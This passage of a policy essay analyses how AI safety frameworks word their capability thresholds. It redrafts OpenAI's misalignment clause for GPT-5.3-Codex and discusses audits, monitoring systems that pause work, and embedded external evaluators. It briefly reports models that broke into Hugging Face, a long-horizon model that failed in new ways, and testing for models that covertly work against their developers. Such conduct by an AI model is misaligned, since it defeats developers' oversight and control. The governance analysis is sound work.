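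Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. New York legislators came close to deciding this with a bill that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban that California's law did not include, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York then amended its Act to align it with California's.

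### What the trigger should cover

If companies keep using capability thresholds, they can at least write them more broadly. A threshold could cover any ability that gives significant help towards a stated harm, then list examples and say that the list is not complete. OpenAI's "including" leaves it unclear whether its list is complete. The broad definition would determine when the duty applies, and staff would use the list to decide what to test for routinely.

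Broad wording makes a threshold vaguer. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) reports that one of the main criticisms of existing frameworks is that readers can reasonably disagree about phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". He quotes British government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model has reached one. A broad definition alone will rarely meet that standard. Adding a list of examples helps, because a model that can do something on the list has clearly reached the threshold, and disagreement is confined to abilities that nobody foresaw.

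Within the trigger, drafters should join alternative signs of danger with "or". They should move any condition that might excuse the company into an exemption and join the exemption's parts with "and". This produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, a rule triggered by any one of three positive tests flagged about 14% of safe models. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the trigger requires the company to do. Few companies would mind logging a model's activity because of a false alarm, but most would mind cancelling a release. It therefore makes sense to attach safeguards that take little effort to a trigger that applies easily, and to require more evidence, such as two positive tests out of three, before a company must stop work.

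The company should also have to prove that it qualifies for an exemption, because it holds nearly all the evidence. This can be unfair. Iraq, for example, could not prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons, even though it very probably had. The requirement is less unfair if the drafters say in advance what proof would be enough, so that the company can collect it as it goes along, and if a company that fails to prove its case only has to add a safeguard.

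### How to measure it

Many thresholds set cut-offs for two quantities that can be traded off against each other. Members of the missile control regime dealt with this by considering what a missile could carry if it flew a shorter distance. AI has a similar trade-off between how often a model succeeds and how much each attempt costs. For example, a threshold might cover a model that finds working exploits in at least 20% of attempts *and* costs no more than $50 per attempt.

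| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Average cost per working exploit | Meets both cut-offs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $100 | $200 | No |
| B | 5% | $2 | $40 | No |
| C | 20% | $50 | $250 | Yes |

The threshold covers only model C, which has the highest cost per exploit. An attacker would prefer model B, which costs a sixth as much per exploit. A threshold that applied when the average cost per exploit was $250 or less would cover all three models. This average is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it assumes that failed attempts do the attacker no harm. That is reasonable for someone searching a private copy of software, but not for someone attacking a live network whose owner is watching. Drafters therefore need a reason to think that a lower cost per attempt would make up for a lower success rate in the kind of attack they want to cover.

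Baselines should be fixed. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across companies. A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages, but a company can reduce this problem by running its comparison group once, keeping the results and giving later models the same tasks. That works only until the tasks leak or become too easy. When the baseline has to change, the company could apply both the old and new versions to one generation of models, so that outsiders can see how much of a lower score is due to the change.

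Testers should also measure what a model can do with everything a capable user would give it. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI acknowledges that results depend on both the model and its "harness", the software that lets it use tools and recover from mistakes. It also recommends that a report specify what claim the test was designed to support. That would make it easier to notice when a company uses a test of isolated skills as evidence about whole attacks. This testing is expensive. Five optional tools can be switched on or off in 32 combinations, and no company will test them all. Testing the strongest practical combination is usually a fair substitute, but one run is not enough because a model can occasionally do worse with more tools.

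Early warning levels would help with thresholds that describe the end of a long process. To show that a model can take a team from an idea to a finished weapon, a company needs evidence about every stage, but one doubtful stage lets the company conclude that the model can't. Nobody can ethically run the full test, so there will always be a doubtful stage. Pistillo proposes replacing loosely defined capability levels with "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, which testers can measure separately and sooner. He wants standards bodies such as ISO or the American institute NIST to agree on a common list, so that companies don't each choose the components that suit them.

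A warning has to come early enough to be useful. If a company takes six months to build a safeguard and releases a new model every two months, the warning must come three models before the dangerous one. The company must also be required to act on the warning, even if only by starting work on the safeguard, or it can acknowledge the warning and change nothing. Earlier warnings include more false ones, and some components of a threshold, such as general programming skill, are so useful for ordinary work that every good model will have them.

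### Closing the workarounds

Even careful drafters will miss some ways around a threshold, so they may want to add a general clause against circumvention. The clause must still let a company avoid a duty by making its model less dangerous. If a company removes pathogen data from its training material and finds that the model can no longer help with weapons, it has done what the threshold was meant to encourage.

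The clause should target changes that make a model fail a condition while it remains dangerous. One version would count a model as meeting a condition if an ordinary user could cheaply bring it to that level, for instance with a different instruction, a common tool or more attempts. Investigators would not have to prove what the company intended, which was the hardest thing to establish about the Russian missile. But people would argue about what counts as "cheaply". Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it for very little money, so the clause might cover nearly every capable model that is open to public download. Some critics would welcome that, but drafters should decide openly whether they want it.

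Someone outside the company should make the final decision on what the rule means. Gallagher points out that there is currently nobody to do this before a release. An outside interpreter would slow decisions down, would need access to closely guarded company secrets, and might know less about the models than the people who built them. The company could reduce the delay by asking general questions in advance. OpenAI was already expecting to reach its High cyber threshold months before it did, which left plenty of time to ask whether the autonomy condition limited the duty.

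A company should not be able to reinterpret its rule in the same document that announces a model. A new reading or amendment should apply only to models that the company starts testing after it publishes the change. If the wording is ambiguous for the current model, the company should have to follow the stricter reading. Similarly, courts often read an unclear term in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. SB 53 is more lenient, because it gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, and the model may already be on sale by then.

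Sometimes the current rule will be foolish, and the company will have to follow it for one more model. The outside interpreter could be allowed to grant exceptions. Without some way to get an exception, companies would probably write vaguer rules to protect themselves from their own mistakes.

### OpenAI's misalignment clause, redrafted

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI's safeguards against a misaligned model depended on long-range autonomy. A clause along these lines would have settled it:

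> OpenAI will apply safeguards against misalignment to every model that it treats as High or Critical in cybersecurity, whenever it runs the model with tools, including in training and testing. OpenAI may omit the safeguards only if a validated test shows that the model lacks long-range autonomy *and* an outside reviewer who has seen the evidence agrees in writing.

The clause keeps the autonomy condition, but OpenAI now has to show that autonomy is absent. The words "treats as" cover a model that OpenAI rates High as a precaution. The clause omits "large-scale internal deployment", so nobody has to decide whether an evaluation like the one in July counts as a deployment.

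"Validated" needs a definition, or it will become a new way to avoid the threshold. A test could reasonably count as validated if it has reliably detected long-range autonomy in systems known to have it, using a pass mark that OpenAI fixed before testing the new model. Establishing reliability takes many trials. If a test detects autonomy in ten independent cases out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident of a rate of at least 90%, OpenAI would need 29 detections in a row. A few dozen versions of the same case would not count as independent, so assembling enough cases could take a lot of work.

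Under this clause, the duty would apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI treated the model as High. To omit the safeguards, OpenAI would need a validated test of long-range autonomy. It said in February that it had no robust one, so it could not use the exemption.

A reviewer might well have agreed with OpenAI about the facts, but the outside tests gave conflicting results. Under the redraft, such a conflict is a reason to keep the safeguards until someone resolves it. OpenAI would have needed a way to interrupt the model during internal use, which its monitoring at the time did not provide. It might have had to restrict staff access or delay the release until it had one.

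| Way to avoid the safeguards | OpenAI's February reading | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Argue that nobody has shown long-range autonomy | Possible | Not possible |
| Argue that internal use is not large-scale | Possible | Not possible |
| Argue that a test is not a deployment | Possible | Not possible |
| Judge the model to be below High | Possible | Possible |
| Rewrite the framework | Possible | Possible, but visible |

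The redraft makes a High rating matter more, which also gives a developer more reason to avoid one. If a High rating had brought heavier duties, OpenAI might have looked harder for a reason to rate GPT-5.3-Codex lower, and it could have pointed to its requirement that a model excel on three separate tests. Because fixing one clause gives a developer more reason to exploit the next weakest condition, the drafters would have to change the cyber threshold too, for example by making a strong result on any realistic test of whole attacks enough to meet it.

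### What the stricter clause would cost

Many models rated High for cyber capability may be harmless inside the company, but OpenAI would still have to monitor all of them. If a company ran ten such models equally often and only one was dangerous, nine-tenths of the monitoring budget would be spent on safe ones.

That is a real drawback, but a broad trigger is easier to accept when the first response is small. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback in August and limited it this way. In the system that OpenAI describes, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and send only suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which use far more computing power. If those investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

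A more serious objection is that there is no good test for autonomy, so the redrafted exemption may look generous but be impossible to use, perhaps for years. OpenAI's experience suggests how hard autonomy is to measure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

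Until somebody builds a valid test of autonomy, the clause effectively applies to all High cyber models, and the drafters should say so. That is still the right rule for a company that can't tell which of its models are autonomous, and the possibility of an exemption gives the company a reason to fund better tests. OpenAI built new evaluations after the failures. These could be a start if they also detect autonomy in the models that broke into Hugging Face, which are the clearest known cases.

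Drafters should worry most about the objection that companies may abandon a commitment they can't avoid. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Five European countries gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, which is well drafted, for a similar reason.

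A promise with a broad trigger can be more useful than one with a narrow trigger, even if the company is less likely to keep it. Suppose a narrow trigger catches 30% of dangerous models and the company has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, while a broad trigger catches 95%. The narrow promise covers 28.5% of dangerous models on average, and the broad one covers more as long as the company is more than 30% likely to keep it. The comparison changes if a company that drops one commitment tends to drop others at the same time, or if the broad promise makes people less careful.

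How likely a company is to abandon a promise also depends on what the promise demands. Anthropic gave up a promise to stop even if its rivals continued, which could have made it lose its place in the industry. The redrafted clause requires monitoring, and OpenAI adopted much the same monitoring without needing another company to go first. For promises as demanding as a long pause, no wording will do much good unless the same rule binds competitors. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

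Companies could write stricter commitments by adopting what their peers have already written. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18% and calculated that a company that adopted the best practices already found among its peers would score 54%. These scores cover only what companies wrote, and some of the best-looking commitments may be the hardest to keep.

### Dean Ball's case for flexibility

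Many supporters of SB 53 liked it because it did not tell companies what to write. A California State Assembly analysis says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for its disclosures. Anthropic endorsed it partly because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment.

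Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has made perhaps the best argument for this approach. As Gallagher summarizes it, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. If a legislature had written a test for long-range autonomy into law in 2023, the test would probably have been useless by 2026. Companies might then have kept passing it, with the state's approval, long after it stopped measuring anything important.

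Ball has links to several sides of the debate. His *Biography* lists METR and a new auditing institute among the groups he advises, and *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI recruited him in June to lead a policy team. His support for the California law predates that job. He called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices" before the governor signed it, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

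His argument is convincing about tests and pass marks, which go out of date quickly. It is weaker against most of the drafting choices above, because they have little to do with the state of the technology. These include who has to prove an exemption, whether conditions are joined by "and" or "or", and whether a company may reinterpret its rule on release day. The wording of the biological weapons ban has lasted since 1972 because it doesn't mention any particular technique. A law could fix these drafting choices and leave the choice of test to people who can revise it every few months.

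That leaves the question of who those people should be. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she thinks the record of 2026 shows the problem with letting the companies write them.

### Standard-setters and auditors in 2026

Financial accounting offers one model. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies, so the companies don't write their own. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a more competitive version for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies that compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition might produce better methods, but it could also let a company choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

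An audit can only be as strict as the standard it checks against. Gallagher expects Anthropic would easily pass an audit against the document it wrote for SB 53, because that document requires so little. A good standard also needs someone to check that it is met. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits from 2030 (California Assembly, 2025), but the final law left them out. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Ball advises, has begun to develop methods for such audits.

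In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. By the summer, stronger oversight was under discussion. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes a report in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident that the White House might consider an independent regulator, and a call from Google DeepMind's chief executive for a dedicated oversight body. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among state and foreign governments that companies should publish frameworks, but this leaves the wording to the companies.

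OpenAI has also become more favourable to outside checks. It has called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs harmonized frameworks, as well as public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Harmonized wording would make companies easier to compare, but would also spread any loophole to all of them.

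The most concrete progress has been in giving outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September several company leaders endorsed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. A claim that a model lacks long-range autonomy would be a good one to test.

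On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out are a useful guide to what an outside reviewer might get:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans another assessment of its monitoring.
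- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. A reviewer who had to approve an exemption would need the same right, so that readers could tell a finding of safety from a failure to get the evidence.

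The access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet the pledge. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is reassuring, but an assessor is less clearly independent if it might one day sell itself to the company it assesses.

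None of the four is responsible for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold or for interpreting the Preparedness Framework. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include dispute resolution, but as part of the rules for the assessments themselves. Transluce's work comes closest to what the redrafted clause would need. Its staff will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's evaluations and report to both the company and the public, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Someone would have to examine and report on a test of long-range autonomy in the same way before it could be called validated.
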